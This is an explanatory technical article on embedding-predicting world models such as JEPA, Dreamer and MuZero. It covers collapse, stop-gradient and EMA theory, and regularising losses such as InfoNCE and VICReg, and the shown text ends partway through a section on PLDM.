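# World models that predict embeddings instead of images: how they work and what people can no longer read in them

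## What does it mean to predict an embedding instead of an image?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next in an environment, usually given an action. A robot's control program can use one to test a movement before the robot makes it. The robot's input is mostly camera images, so the natural thing to predict is the next image, and many world models do this. Anyone can look at the predicted image and judge whether it is sensible.

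Another family of world models predicts an embedding of the next image instead of the image itself. One network turns each image into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and a second network learns to predict the next embedding. Supporters argue that this saves capacity, because a vector can leave out details such as carpet texture and flickering light. But it also makes the model's predictions harder to check, because a person can't see a block falling off a table by looking at the vector, as they could in a predicted image.

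"World model" is a loose term. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of the field, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that the term has come to stand for everything current AI systems lack. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) gives a more usable definition with three conditions. The model must keep a state that summarises more than the current observation, the state must change over time in a way that predicts the future, and it must reflect the consequences of the agent's actions. An image classifier does not meet this definition, and neither does a video generator that produces plausible clips but keeps no stable state.

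### The parts, with a robot arm as the example

Suppose a robot arm stands over a table, a camera looks down from above, and the arm has to push a wooden block into a marked corner. (The numbers in this example are invented, to give a sense of scale.)

At time $t$ the camera produces an *observation* $o_t$, an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers. A neural network called the *encoder* $E$ turns this image into an *embedding* $z_t = E(o_t)$ of 256 numbers. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers stand for, so after training the block's position might be encoded in just two of them or spread across all 256. Some models instead use a grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image.

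The *action* $a_t$ is a command such as "move the gripper two centimetres left". The *predictor* $P$ takes the embedding and the action and computes an estimate of the next embedding:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t)$$

The hat marks a prediction. Once the arm has moved, the camera takes a new image, the encoder computes the actual $z_{t+1}$ from it, and a program can measure how far apart the predicted and actual vectors are.

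To look further ahead, the program feeds $\hat z_{t+1}$ and the next action into the predictor to get $\hat z_{t+2}$, and so on. This chain of embeddings is called a *rollout*. Only the first embedding comes from the camera, and the predictor computes each later one from the one before it, so errors can build up.

A *decoder* $D$ turns an embedding back into an image. Some world models train a decoder along with the rest of the model. Models that learn purely by predicting embeddings have no decoder, but a researcher can train a *post-hoc decoder* on the finished model's embeddings.

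One photograph doesn't show whether the block is lying still or sliding. Kim therefore defines the state over the whole history of observations and actions,

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t), \qquad z_t = \phi(h_t),$$

and defines the world model as a probability distribution over next states, $p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$. In practice designers often feed the encoder a short stack of recent frames, or add a network with memory. The formulas below keep the simpler $E(o_t)$, where $o_t$ may stand for such a stack.

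The action input matters because a model trained only on recordings of successful pushes can learn that the block ends up in the corner without learning what would have happened if the arm had pushed the other way. Kim describes it as a standard result from causal inference that passively observed sequences alone don't determine what happens under a different action. So the training data has to include varied actions, or the designer has to add assumptions about causes.

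### Three training signals

Once the designs of the encoder and predictor are fixed, the designer still has to choose what training will compare the predictions with. This choice largely determines what information the embedding retains.

The oldest option is *reconstruction*. The decoder draws the predicted next image, and training reduces the difference from the real one:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert D(P(E(o_t), a_t)) - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

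Dreamer, a series of reinforcement-learning agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses a probabilistic relative of this loss. With $s_t$ for the model's internal state and $r_t$ for the reward, it is roughly

$$L_{\text{Dreamer}} = -\ln p(o_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\, q(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) \,\big\Vert\, p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \,\big]$$

The first term is small when the decoder can reconstruct the image from the state. The second is small when the reward can be predicted accurately from the state. The third is a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the state predicted before the new image arrives with the state computed afterward, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

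Dreamer also predicts embeddings. Its rollouts run entirely in the compact state, without drawing images. It differs in the first term, which trains the state to carry enough information to redraw the image. Training therefore produces a working decoder, which a person can use to view any rollout.

A well-known weakness of reconstruction is that squared error weights every pixel equally. If the block covers 20 by 20 pixels, it takes up less than one percent of the image, while the table's wood grain takes up most of the rest, so the grain can affect the error far more than the block does.

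MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without a copy of the rules, goes to the other extreme. Its training ignores what the next observation looks like. From each predicted embedding, small networks compute the reward $\hat r$, the value $\hat v$ (an estimate of all future reward) and the policy $\hat\pi$ (the probability of choosing each action), and training compares these with recorded targets over $K$ steps:

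$$L_{\text{MuZero}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ \ell^r(\hat r_{t+k}, r_{t+k}) + \ell^v(\hat v_{t+k}, v_{t+k}) + \ell^p(\hat \pi_{t+k}, \pi_{t+k}) \Big]$$

The full loss also has a small penalty on large weights. A model trained only this way is *value-equivalent*. If the colour of the block never affects the reward, the loss doesn't require the embedding to include colour. The training signal also contains little information. If the arm gets a reward only when the block reaches the corner, it may make thousands of pushes without getting one, and the model learns almost nothing from those pushes about how blocks move.

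*Latent self-prediction* sits between the two. Training compares the predicted embedding with the encoder's own embedding of what happened next:

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \lVert P(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Every push now yields a target of 256 numbers, whether or not it earns a reward, and no network has to generate visual details such as wood grain. But this loss is exactly zero if the encoder gives every image the same vector $c$ and the predictor always returns $c$. This failure is called *collapse*, and it happens because the encoder produces the target as well as the input.

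Even without collapse, a low $L_{\text{latent}}$ is weak evidence that the model is useful for control. Kim's general proposition is that a state can be sufficient for predicting observations and still lose distinctions that matter for reward. In the example, the arm moves in every frame and the block moves in few, so an embedding that tracks the arm precisely and the block hardly at all could score very well on prediction but would be useless for the task.

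Many systems add these losses together. Kim arranges world models on a line from "observation-faithful" to "task-relevant", with pixel reconstruction at one end, embedding prediction in the middle and value-equivalent models further along. The ordering is helpful, but Kim puts EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 with MuZero under the heading "Bellman-relevant statistics only", meaning rewards and values. That heading fits only MuZero, because the other two add a latent self-prediction term to the reward and value terms. EfficientZero's designers introduced theirs because the model learned too slowly from reward alone.

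### Planning without drawing anything

A trained world model doesn't choose actions. A planner does, by using the model to compare possible futures.

Give the robot a photograph $o_g$ of the block sitting in the corner. The encoder turns it into a goal embedding $E(o_g)$. For any candidate sequence of $H$ actions, the planner runs a rollout and measures how far its final embedding lies from the goal:

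$$J(a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}) = \lVert \hat z_{t+H} - E(o_g) \rVert^2$$

Where the designer has a reward signal instead of a goal photograph, the planner can look for the sequence with the highest predicted return,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k R(\hat z_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) + \gamma^H V(\hat z_{t+H}),$$

where $R$ and $V$ are learned networks for reward and value, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below one, discounts later rewards. The value term stands in for everything after the last predicted step, which lets a planner with a short horizon take distant consequences into account.

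Five moves in two dimensions make ten continuous numbers, far too many combinations to try them all. A common way to search is the *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s for estimating the probability of rare events. For the arm it might run like this:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a wide bell curve centred on "don't move".
2. Roll each one out with the predictor and compute its cost $J$.
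3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Move the centre of the bell curve to the average of those 30, and set its width to their spread.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new curve, ten rounds in all, and return the final centre as the plan.

In the first round, most sequences miss the block. A few nudge it towards the corner, and the next round samples around those. The search calls the predictor 15,000 times (300 sequences, five steps, ten rounds) without producing an image.

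The arm makes only the first one or two of the five moves. The camera then takes a new picture, and the planner starts again from the new embedding. This is called *model-predictive control*. It limits how much errors compound, because each new picture replaces a predicted embedding with one computed from what the camera sees. If the block slips, the next plan starts from the block's new position.

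Other planners use the same parts. MuZero searches a tree of possible moves, and Dreamer uses rollouts to train a separate policy network that then acts directly.

Scoring by distance to a goal embedding assumes that states close together in embedding space are also close together in the task. With the encoder that tracks the arm but barely registers the block, a plan gets an excellent score if it moves the arm to its position in the goal photograph and leaves the block behind. Kim warns that semantically useful representations "are not automatically planning-friendly". A person watching a predicted video would notice this mistake at once, but the planner's log shows only a small value for $J$.

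### Where the idea came from

AI researchers usually trace world models to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries small models of external reality and of its own possible actions (蒋). The modern neural version dates from 2018. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built it from three parts: a network that compressed images into a small vector, a recurrent network that predicted the next vector, and a simple controller that learned inside the resulting simulation. The Dreamer series grew out of this design.

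The idea that a state should consist of predictions has a separate origin in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001). Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed describing a situation by a list of probabilities, each for the outcome of a test, given the history so far. One test might be whether the camera will show the block against the wall if the arm pushes left twice. They showed that an environment with $n$ hidden states never needs more than $n$ tests. Each probability concerns something observable, so a person can read it. Latent self-prediction keeps the principle that a good state predicts the future, but it predicts another learned vector, so a person can no longer read the predictions.

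Work on still images provided evidence that a network could learn from its own embeddings. BYOL ("Bootstrap Your Own Latent"), published in 2020 by Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues at DeepMind, takes two distorted copies of one photograph. It trains a network to predict, from the first copy, the embedding that a slowly updated version of the same network computes for the second. It doesn't reconstruct pixels or contrast different photographs. The network could have collapsed by giving every photograph the same embedding, but a simple linear classifier on its embeddings reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test. The same method can be used to train a world model if the two copies are replaced with observations from one moment and the next, and the action is added as an input.

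Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made predicting embeddings the centre of a research programme in a 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". The paper, which reports no experiments, sketches an agent that plans by searching for actions whose predicted outcomes score low on a set of cost functions, including built-in ones that act as guardrails. It proposes that the agent's world model be a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. A JEPA embeds a context and a target, and predicts the target's embedding from the context's.

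LeCun's main argument concerns uncertainty. Suppose the block is teetering on an edge and may tip either way. A network trained on squared pixel error minimizes its error by predicting the average of the two outcomes, an image with a faint block in each position. A JEPA can handle this in two ways. Its encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, which is fine for flicker but bad for a falling block, since where the block lands matters. Or the predictor can take an extra input whose different values produce different futures. The plain loss $L_{\text{latent}}$ above includes no such input, so a model trained on it will also tend towards an average when several outcomes are possible. An average of two embeddings may match no real situation, and people can't see that it is wrong as they can with a blurred image.

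### The programme in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta to build this kind of model at his own company. In November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg he was leaving, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The new company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris and raised $1.03 billion in seed funding in March 2026. LeCun is executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive. LeCun was already using the name AMI at Meta. In a talk from that time, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he explains that it stands for Advanced Machine Intelligence and that the researchers pronounce it like the French word for "friend".

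AMI Labs says its models ignore "unpredictable details" and "make predictions in representation space", which is latent self-prediction. It wants to apply them to industrial process control, robotics and healthcare, among other fields. Engineers, doctors and regulators in these fields will want to know what a model predicted and why. So far these are only plans, and the company doesn't expect to have a product to sell for about five years.

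Most world models still generate something a person can look at. Wang and colleagues sorted 163 systems from 2018 to mid-2026 by method and found that 100 use diffusion or autoregressive generation, the techniques behind AI video, while five are JEPAs. That count exaggerates the gap, because the survey focuses on models that could replace simulators and leaves out representation learning without actions. Generating pixels also doesn't make a model fully inspectable. Only six of the 163 systems let a user query an object's state or a physical parameter while the model runs. A predicted video shows roughly where an object is, but the user still has to measure its position from the picture.

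Results for JEPAs in control are improving quickly. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains next-embedding prediction jointly with a generator that turns random noise into plausible actions. The planner uses the generator's output to guide its search and scores sampled actions with the predictor, much as in the block example. Compared with earlier JEPAs, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and planning ran 32.3 times faster. On tasks that need long sequences of actions, success was still only 46.2%, up from 10.9%.

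## Why can latent prediction collapse, and why does a stopped gradient help?

In *full collapse*, the failure described above, every image gets the same vector. In *partial collapse*, the embeddings still differ between images, but only along a few directions, so 256 numbers may hold no more information than five would. Minimising $L_{\text{latent}}$ alone pushes an encoder towards both. Yet BYOL and many later systems train on nearly this loss and learn useful embeddings. Much of the difference comes from one change to the training update, the *stop-gradient*. An encoder with a single weight is enough to show why it helps.

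### An encoder with one weight

Replace the camera image with a single number $x$ that has mean zero and variance 1. Its next value $x'$ has the same variance and a correlation of 0.9 with $x$. The encoder multiplies by a weight $w$, so the embedding is $wx$, and the predictor multiplies the embedding by $p$. The average loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(pwx - wx')^2\big] = w^2(p^2 - 1.8p + 1).$$

Whatever $w$ is, the best predictor is $p = 0.9$, which leaves $L = 0.19w^2$. The 0.19 is the share of the next value's variance that $x$ doesn't determine. No predictor can reduce that share, but shrinking $w$ still reduces the loss.

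Ordinary gradient descent finds this shortcut. The derivative is $0.38w$, so a step of size 0.1 multiplies $w$ by 0.962, and after 100 steps about 2% of $w$ is left. If $w$ started at 1, the loss has fallen from 0.19 to less than 0.0001, but the model predicts $x'$ exactly as well as it did at the start.

When the embedding has two entries, the same arithmetic produces partial collapse. Suppose one entry tracks the robot's gripper, with a step-to-step correlation of 0.99, and an independent entry tracks which way a wobbling block leans, with a correlation of 0.5. An entry with correlation $\rho$ adds $(1-\rho^2)w^2$ to the loss, so the less predictable entry shrinks faster. After 100 steps, the gripper entry keeps 67% of its size and the block entry keeps less than a millionth. The loss would shrink an equally unpredictable entry just as fast if it tracked camera flicker instead of the block.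 *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) describes a similar problem with text. When a sentence has several plausible endings, an encoder can lower the loss by giving them all nearly the same embedding.

To see what a stop-gradient changes, note that $w$ appears in the loss twice, once in the prediction $pwx$ and once in the target $wx'$. The derivative has a part for each:

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \underbrace{2pw(p-0.9)}_{\text{through the prediction}} + \underbrace{2w(1-0.9p)}_{\text{through the target}}$$

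At $p = 0.9$, the prediction part is zero and the target part is $0.38w$, so all of the shrinking comes from training the target to be easier to predict. A stop-gradient removes the target part. The program still computes the target with the current encoder, but treats the result as a constant when computing the update. The remaining part, $2pw(p-0.9)$, is zero at $p = 0.9$, so $w$ no longer shrinks.

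With the stop-gradient, the collapsed solution $w = 0$ still has zero loss, but gradient descent no longer pulls the encoder toward it as long as the predictor is accurate. With a step size of 0.1, each step shrinks $w$ by about 7% at $p = 1.2$ and increases it by 4% at $p = 0.5$.

### What the theorems cover

The most detailed theory concerns linear encoders. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) analyses an environment with $n$ separate states. The encoder is a table $\Phi$ with one row of $k$ numbers for each state, the predictor is a $k \times k$ matrix $P$, and the matrix $T$ holds the probabilities of moving between states. The paper proves that $\Phi^\top\Phi$ never changes during training if the gradient is stopped at the target, the predictor is always the best one for the current encoder, and the updates are infinitely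 small.

The proof is short. Let $R$ hold the average prediction error for each state, weighted by how often the state occurs. A best-fitting linear predictor leaves errors that are orthogonal to its inputs, so $\Phi^\top R = 0$. The stop-gradient update moves the encoder in the direction $-RP^\top$, which gives

$$\Phi^\top\dot\Phi \;\propto\; -\Phi^\top R P^\top = 0.$$

The columns of $\Phi$ therefore keep their lengths and the angles between them. They can rotate together, but they can't shrink or merge. (The single weight $w$ had no room to rotate, so it stood still.)

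The rotation is where the encoder learns something. For this part Tang and colleagues add assumptions: the columns start out orthonormal, all starting states are equally likely, and $T$ is symmetric, so that a move from state $i$ to state $j$ is as likely as the reverse. Under these assumptions the quantity

$$f(\Phi) = \mathrm{Tr}\big[(\Phi^\top T\Phi)^\top(\Phi^\top T\Phi)\big]$$

never decreases. It is largest when the columns span the $k$ eigenvectors of $T$ with the largest absolute eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a feature, one number per state, whose expected value after a step is $\lambda$ times its present value. Features with $\lambda$ near 1 or −1 are the most predictable, so the encoder tends to move towards them. It need not arrive. In a two-state example, an encoder that starts near the wrong eigenvector gets stuck at a point where the best predictor is zero.

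"Non-collapse" in this sense still allows an encoder with a single column to give every state the same number, which is full collapse by the usual definition. A constant feature is perfectly predictable in every environment, with $\lambda = 1$, so the column can rotate until it is constant while $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stays at 1. With more columns, only one direction can become constant, because the columns are orthogonal.

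Tang and colleagues also tested what happens without the conditions. In 100 random environments, they started with two orthogonal columns and measured whether the columns lined up. With the full recipe, the columns stayed nearly orthogonal. They began to line up when the researchers either let the gradient flow into the target or added noise to the predictor. Realistic, finite learning rates led to partial collapse, although the encoder still captured some information about $T$.

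Without the symmetry assumption, the columns still don't merge, but $f$ can fall. In a three-state example where states 1 and 2 have identical futures and states 2 and 3 have identical pasts, the encoder mostly stayed as uninformative as it was at the start. Symmetry is a strong assumption for a robot's world, since blocks fall off tables and don't jump back. To handle asymmetric cases, Tang and colleagues train a second encoder that predicts backwards in time. Across 30 tasks in a 3D game environment, the two-encoder version did about as well overall as the ordinary one.

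*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extended the non-collapse theorem to predictors that receive the action and encoders that read a window of past observations. The theorem still requires everything to be linear and the predictor to be optimal, and no reward loss may act on the encoder.

Ni and colleagues also explain where the 0.19 comes from. Ideally, training would compare the prediction with the *average* next embedding. In the one-weight example this ideal loss is $w^2(p-0.9)^2$, which is zero at $p = 0.9$ for any $w$, so shrinking $w$ there cannot lower it. But a robot sees only one next image, so the practical loss compares the prediction with a single sample, which adds the sample's variance, $0.19w^2$. They prove that the practical squared-error loss is in general an upper bound on the ideal one, and that the two are equal in deterministic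 environments. Their result for losses that compare whole distributions has the same form.

A stop-gradient removes this bias from the update but not from the loss. Ni and colleagues prove that training with a stop-gradient can settle at points where the prediction equals the average next embedding. Without the stop-gradient, this isn't guaranteed. A constant encoder also meets this condition, so the result doesn't rule out collapse by itself and has to be read together with the non-collapse theorem.

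Their experiments with nonlinear networks mostly agree with the theory. On four simulated-robot tasks, the encoder produced 50-number embeddings that started at full rank, so they varied in all 50 directions. When the gradient flowed into the target, both the rank and the agent's score dropped, and the rank dropped further in tasks with larger observations. Stopping the gradient made the decline much smaller. None of these tasks used camera images.

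In *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked what changes when the model has a separate predictor for each action. The columns still keep their lengths and angles if they start orthonormal, the predictors are optimal and the gradient is stopped. Working out what the encoder learns also requires assuming that states and actions are uniformly distributed, that transitions are symmetric under every action, and that the transition matrices for all actions have the same eigenvectors. Khetarpal and colleagues call their assumptions strong and impractical, and offer the result as intuition.

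A light switch shows the intuition. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its state tends to persist, with $\lambda = 0.9$. If the agent flips it, the state tends to reverse, with $\lambda = -0.9$. A predictor that doesn't know the action sees an average of zero, so the switch looks unpredictable and the encoder has no reason to represent it. With one predictor per action, it is highly predictable. In general, the encoder without actions ranks features by the square of the average $\lambda$, and the encoder with actions ranks them by the average of $\lambda^2$. The two differ by a variance:

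$$\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_a(\lambda_a)$$

Conditioning on actions favours features that respond differently to different actions, which a planner needs. It also gave better results overall in small grid worlds and classic control tasks.

### The moving-average target and the predictor

Many systems go a step further and, like BYOL, take the target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. After each step, every weight $\xi$ of the copy moves a little towards the matching encoder weight $\theta$:

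$$\xi \leftarrow \alpha\xi + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

This is the *EMA target*. BYOL uses an $\alpha$ between 0.996 and 1. At 0.996, the copy averages roughly the last 250 versions of the encoder. With $\alpha = 0$, the method reduces to a plain stop-gradient.

The predictor matters at least as much. SimSiam, an image method by Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He, uses a stop-gradient without an EMA target. Chen and He suggested that it works by alternating between two problems, choosing targets for a fixed network and then fitting the network to those targets. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) notes that they admitted this doesn't fully explain why the method avoids collapse. Chen and He could remove the predictor if they kept a moving average of each image's embeddings, but training failed completely when they used neither. The one-weight example also collapses without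 a predictor. Removing it amounts to fixing $p = 1$, and $w$ then shrinks by 2% per step even with the stop-gradient.

Real training also doesn't keep the predictor optimal. If $w$ and $p$ learn together at the same small rate, $w^2 - p^2$ stays constant, so the outcome depends on the starting point. From $w = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$, both grow until $p$ reaches 0.9 and $w$ is about 1. From $w = 0.1$ and $p = 2$, the encoder weight $w$ shrinks to zero while $p$ barely changes.

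*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to JEPAs near the collapsed point. For each direction in the embedding, it computes a drive $\gamma$, which makes the direction grow, and a decay $\sigma$, which makes it shrink. The direction escapes collapse if $\gamma/\sigma > 1$. In the one-weight example, the drive is $0.9p$ and the decay is $p^2$, so the ratio is $0.9/p$ and a predictor $p$ above 0.9 prevents escape. Weight decay, the common practice of pulling all weights towards zero, makes escape harder.

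They tested this on more than 800 small JEPAs trained on tables of data. Among models that saw most of each table row as context, normalised accuracy fell from 0.87 with small initial predictors to 0.59 with large ones. The number of directions predicted by the theory to escape also correlated with the number the embeddings ended up using, at about 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on a third. They then designed a predictor that starts close to copying its input. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 37.1% to 42.7%. When they froze this predictor at its starting values, the embeddings collapsed and the gain disappeared, so the predictor has to keep learning. The proof covers only linear models, but the image results are evidence that the idea carries over.

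The evidence on EMA targets is mixed. In De Melo Costa and colleagues' analysis, the speed of the moving average changes how fast a direction grows or decays, but not whether it grows or decays. However, Ni and colleagues found that on 20 grid-world tasks only the EMA target preserved the rank of the embeddings, while a plain stop-gradient lost some, which their own theory doesn't predict. One possible explanation is that the *Drive vs. Decay* analysis holds only near the collapsed point. A network that starts far from it may benefit from a slow target because the predictor has more time to catch up. Mo and Tong, in *Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, list the EMA target's failure to prevent full collapse as one of two main weaknesses of I-JEPA, Meta's JEPA for still images.

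### Training that minimises nothing

With a stopped gradient, the training update is no longer the gradient of the loss being computed. In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, the update does not minimise any loss, as BYOL's designers had conjectured.

If an update is the gradient of some smooth function, differentiating the $w$ part by $p$ must give the same result as differentiating the $p$ part by $w$. In the one-weight example, the two parts are $2pw(p-0.9)$ and $2w^2(p-0.9)$. Their cross-derivatives are $4pw - 1.8w$ and $4pw - 3.6w$, which agree only if $w = 0$, so this training is not gradient descent on any smooth function.

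Ponce and colleagues also prove that for linear models, gradient descent on the original loss always collapses, so minimising a proper objective would be worse here. If stop-gradient or EMA training converges, it generally converges to a point other than the collapsed minimum. In the linear case, these points are generally stable, so longer training won't make the encoder drift away from them.

But linear models can still collapse from some starting values. Ponce and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with one-number inputs, a little weight decay and random starting values. EMA training reached a useful encoder in 92.8% of runs and plain stop-gradient training in 82.0%; in the rest, the encoder shrank to zero. By their formula, with the correlation of 0.9 used above, an encoder can avoid collapse only if the weight decay is below about 0.2.

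The theorem describes where training converges, so it applies only to runs that converge. Ponce and colleagues trained a smaller version of V-JEPA, Meta's video model, for 300,000 steps, once with an EMA target and once with a plain stop-gradient, and neither run converged. The weights kept changing, and the original loss reached its lowest value early and then rose. Accuracy at recognising actions rose at first, then levelled off with the EMA target and fell late in training with the plain stop-gradient. The models still learned something useful, but the theory doesn't yet explain what they learned.

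Without an objective that goes down as the model improves, engineers also can't use the loss to choose between models. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists harder model selection among the drawbacks of V-JEPA's EMA target.

### When the loss falls and the embeddings stay useless

A low loss can even be a bad sign. De Melo Costa and colleagues compared a standard JEPA for tables with one that used their new predictor. In one group of settings, the standard model finished with a lower loss (0.000 versus 0.457) but also a lower accuracy (28.2% versus 43.3%).

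*Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that this mismatch can be a normal, temporary stage of training. The loss drops quickly at first while the embeddings remain useless for any other task. The paper attributes this to the EMA target staying too close to the encoder, which makes prediction trivial. The phase lasted thousands of steps on both images and sensor data. According to the paper, it ends predictably, when the encoder's updates outpace the smoothing of the moving average.

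Other models never recover. *Clin-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to hospital records, describes two runs without a warm-up phase whose embeddings shrank below the study's collapse threshold within 800 to 2,250 steps. The study found no mechanism for more training to restore a collapsed encoder. The loss looks good whether or not a model will recover, so an engineer at step 2,000 can't use it to tell whether more training will help.

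Researchers therefore measure the embeddings directly. One common measure is the *effective rank*, which estimates how many directions the embeddings use. If $q_i$ is the share of the $i$-th singular value in the total, it is

$$\mathrm{ERank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big).$$

It equals 256 if the embeddings vary equally in 256 directions and 1 if they vary in only one. Another check is the spread of the embeddings across a batch. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026), a study of brain recordings, flags a run if the standard deviation stays below 0.01 for 200 steps. It also flags a run if the loss falls below 0.001 within the first 500 steps, because real prediction shouldn't become that good that quickly.

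Embeddings can lose much of their spread while keeping most of their rank. One of the two failed hospital-record runs had vectors 16 times shorter than at the start but nearly the same effective rank, so it had lost scale more than directions. In the one-weight encoder, even when $wx$ shrinks to 2% of its original size, it still determines $x$ exactly, and multiplying it by 50 restores the original embedding. In a real network, noise can hide such small differences. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) recommends also testing directly whether a probe can read a task-relevant quantity from embeddings of data the model hasn't seen.

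That test matters because embeddings can pass the other two and still leave out what the task needs. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compared planners on a task with a cup. One model avoided collapse with an EMA target and two did so with added loss terms, but all three mixed up tipped cups with upright ones, so a planner could count a knocked-over cup as a success.

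## Which added loss terms or fixed parts rule out collapse?

A stop-gradient removes the pull towards collapse, but a constant encoder still has zero loss. Designers can also change the loss so that a constant encoder has a high loss, or freeze the encoder so that it can't become constant.

A simple penalty can prevent collapse in the one-weight encoder, whose original loss, $0.19w^2$, was smallest at $w = 0$. For positive $w$, the penalty is $\mu\max(0, 1-w)$, which grows as the embedding's standard deviation falls below 1. With the penalty added, the total loss is smallest at $w = 0.26$ if $\mu$ is 0.1, and at $w = 1$ if $\mu$ is 0.38 or more.

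This penalty depends only on how much the embeddings vary, not on what causes the variation. If a pendulum clock swings behind the robot's table, an encoder can do well on both loss terms by tracking the clock and ignoring the block. Most remedies guarantee only that the encoder doesn't collapse, so it can still lose information the task needs, as in the example of the tipped cups.

### Contrastive losses

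InfoNCE, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns prediction into a multiple-choice test. For a batch of $B$ predictions, a similarity score $\mathrm{sim}$ and a temperature $\tau$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ln\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat z_i, z_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat z_i, z_j)/\tau)}.$$

A contrastive loss is low when each prediction is more similar to its own target than to the other targets in the batch. A constant encoder gives all $B$ targets in the batch the same embedding, so its loss is $\ln B$, the same as random guessing (about 5.5 for a batch of 256). Any encoder that does better than guessing has a lower loss, so collapse can't be the minimum.

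In 2020 Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola showed that, for embeddings of length 1 and very large batches, this loss splits into two parts. They proposed a simple measure for each:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - z^{+}\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{unif}} = \ln \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $z$ and $z^+$ belong together, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ come from random pairs. Collapse gives perfect alignment but the worst possible uniformity. Uniformity is best when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere.

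An encoder can pass the multiple-choice test with any feature that distinguishes the clips in the batch. If every clip shows a different table, the wood grain is enough.

The method can also become hard to tune as the number of dimensions grows. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) trained encoders on artificial data and measured how well a linear map could recover the true variables. With InfoNCE, the $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect recovery, was 0.9999 for 16 variables but 0.65 for 64. They attribute the drop to the fixed width of the similarity function, which they did not adjust for the larger problems.

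### Variance and covariance terms

VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun published in 2021, needs no comparisons between pairs. Its name stands for variance, invariance and covariance. The invariance term is the squared distance between the embeddings of two distorted copies of an image, and a world model can use its prediction error instead. For embeddings with $d$ entries, the loss is then

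$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{d}\sum_{j}\max\!\big(0,\, 1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)+\epsilon}\big) + \frac{\beta}{d}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j)^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the gradient finite. The variance term is the penalty from the one-weight example, applied to each entry across the batch. The covariance term prevents partial collapse. Without it, all 256 entries could be copies of the gripper's position, each with plenty of variance.

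If both of VICReg's penalties reach zero, the entries are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of about 1 or more, so the embeddings vary in every direction. But the entries can still be largely redundant. Suppose one entry is a Gaussian number $x$ and another is $x$ or $-x$, depending on a coin toss. The two are uncorrelated and have the right variance, so both penalties are zero. Plotted against each other, however, they form an X, and once $x$ is known the other entry adds only one bit. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses this X as a test case and proves that matching any finite number of moments (mean, variance and so on) doesn't determine the distribution.

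PLDM, a world model for planning by Vlad Sobal and colleagues, extends VICReg to video. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give its loss as

$$L_{\text{PLDM}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha L_{\text{var}} + \beta L_{\text{cov}} + \gamma L_{\text{time-sim}} + \zeta L_{\text{time-var}} + \nu L_{\text{time-cov}} + \mu L_{\text{IDM}}.$$

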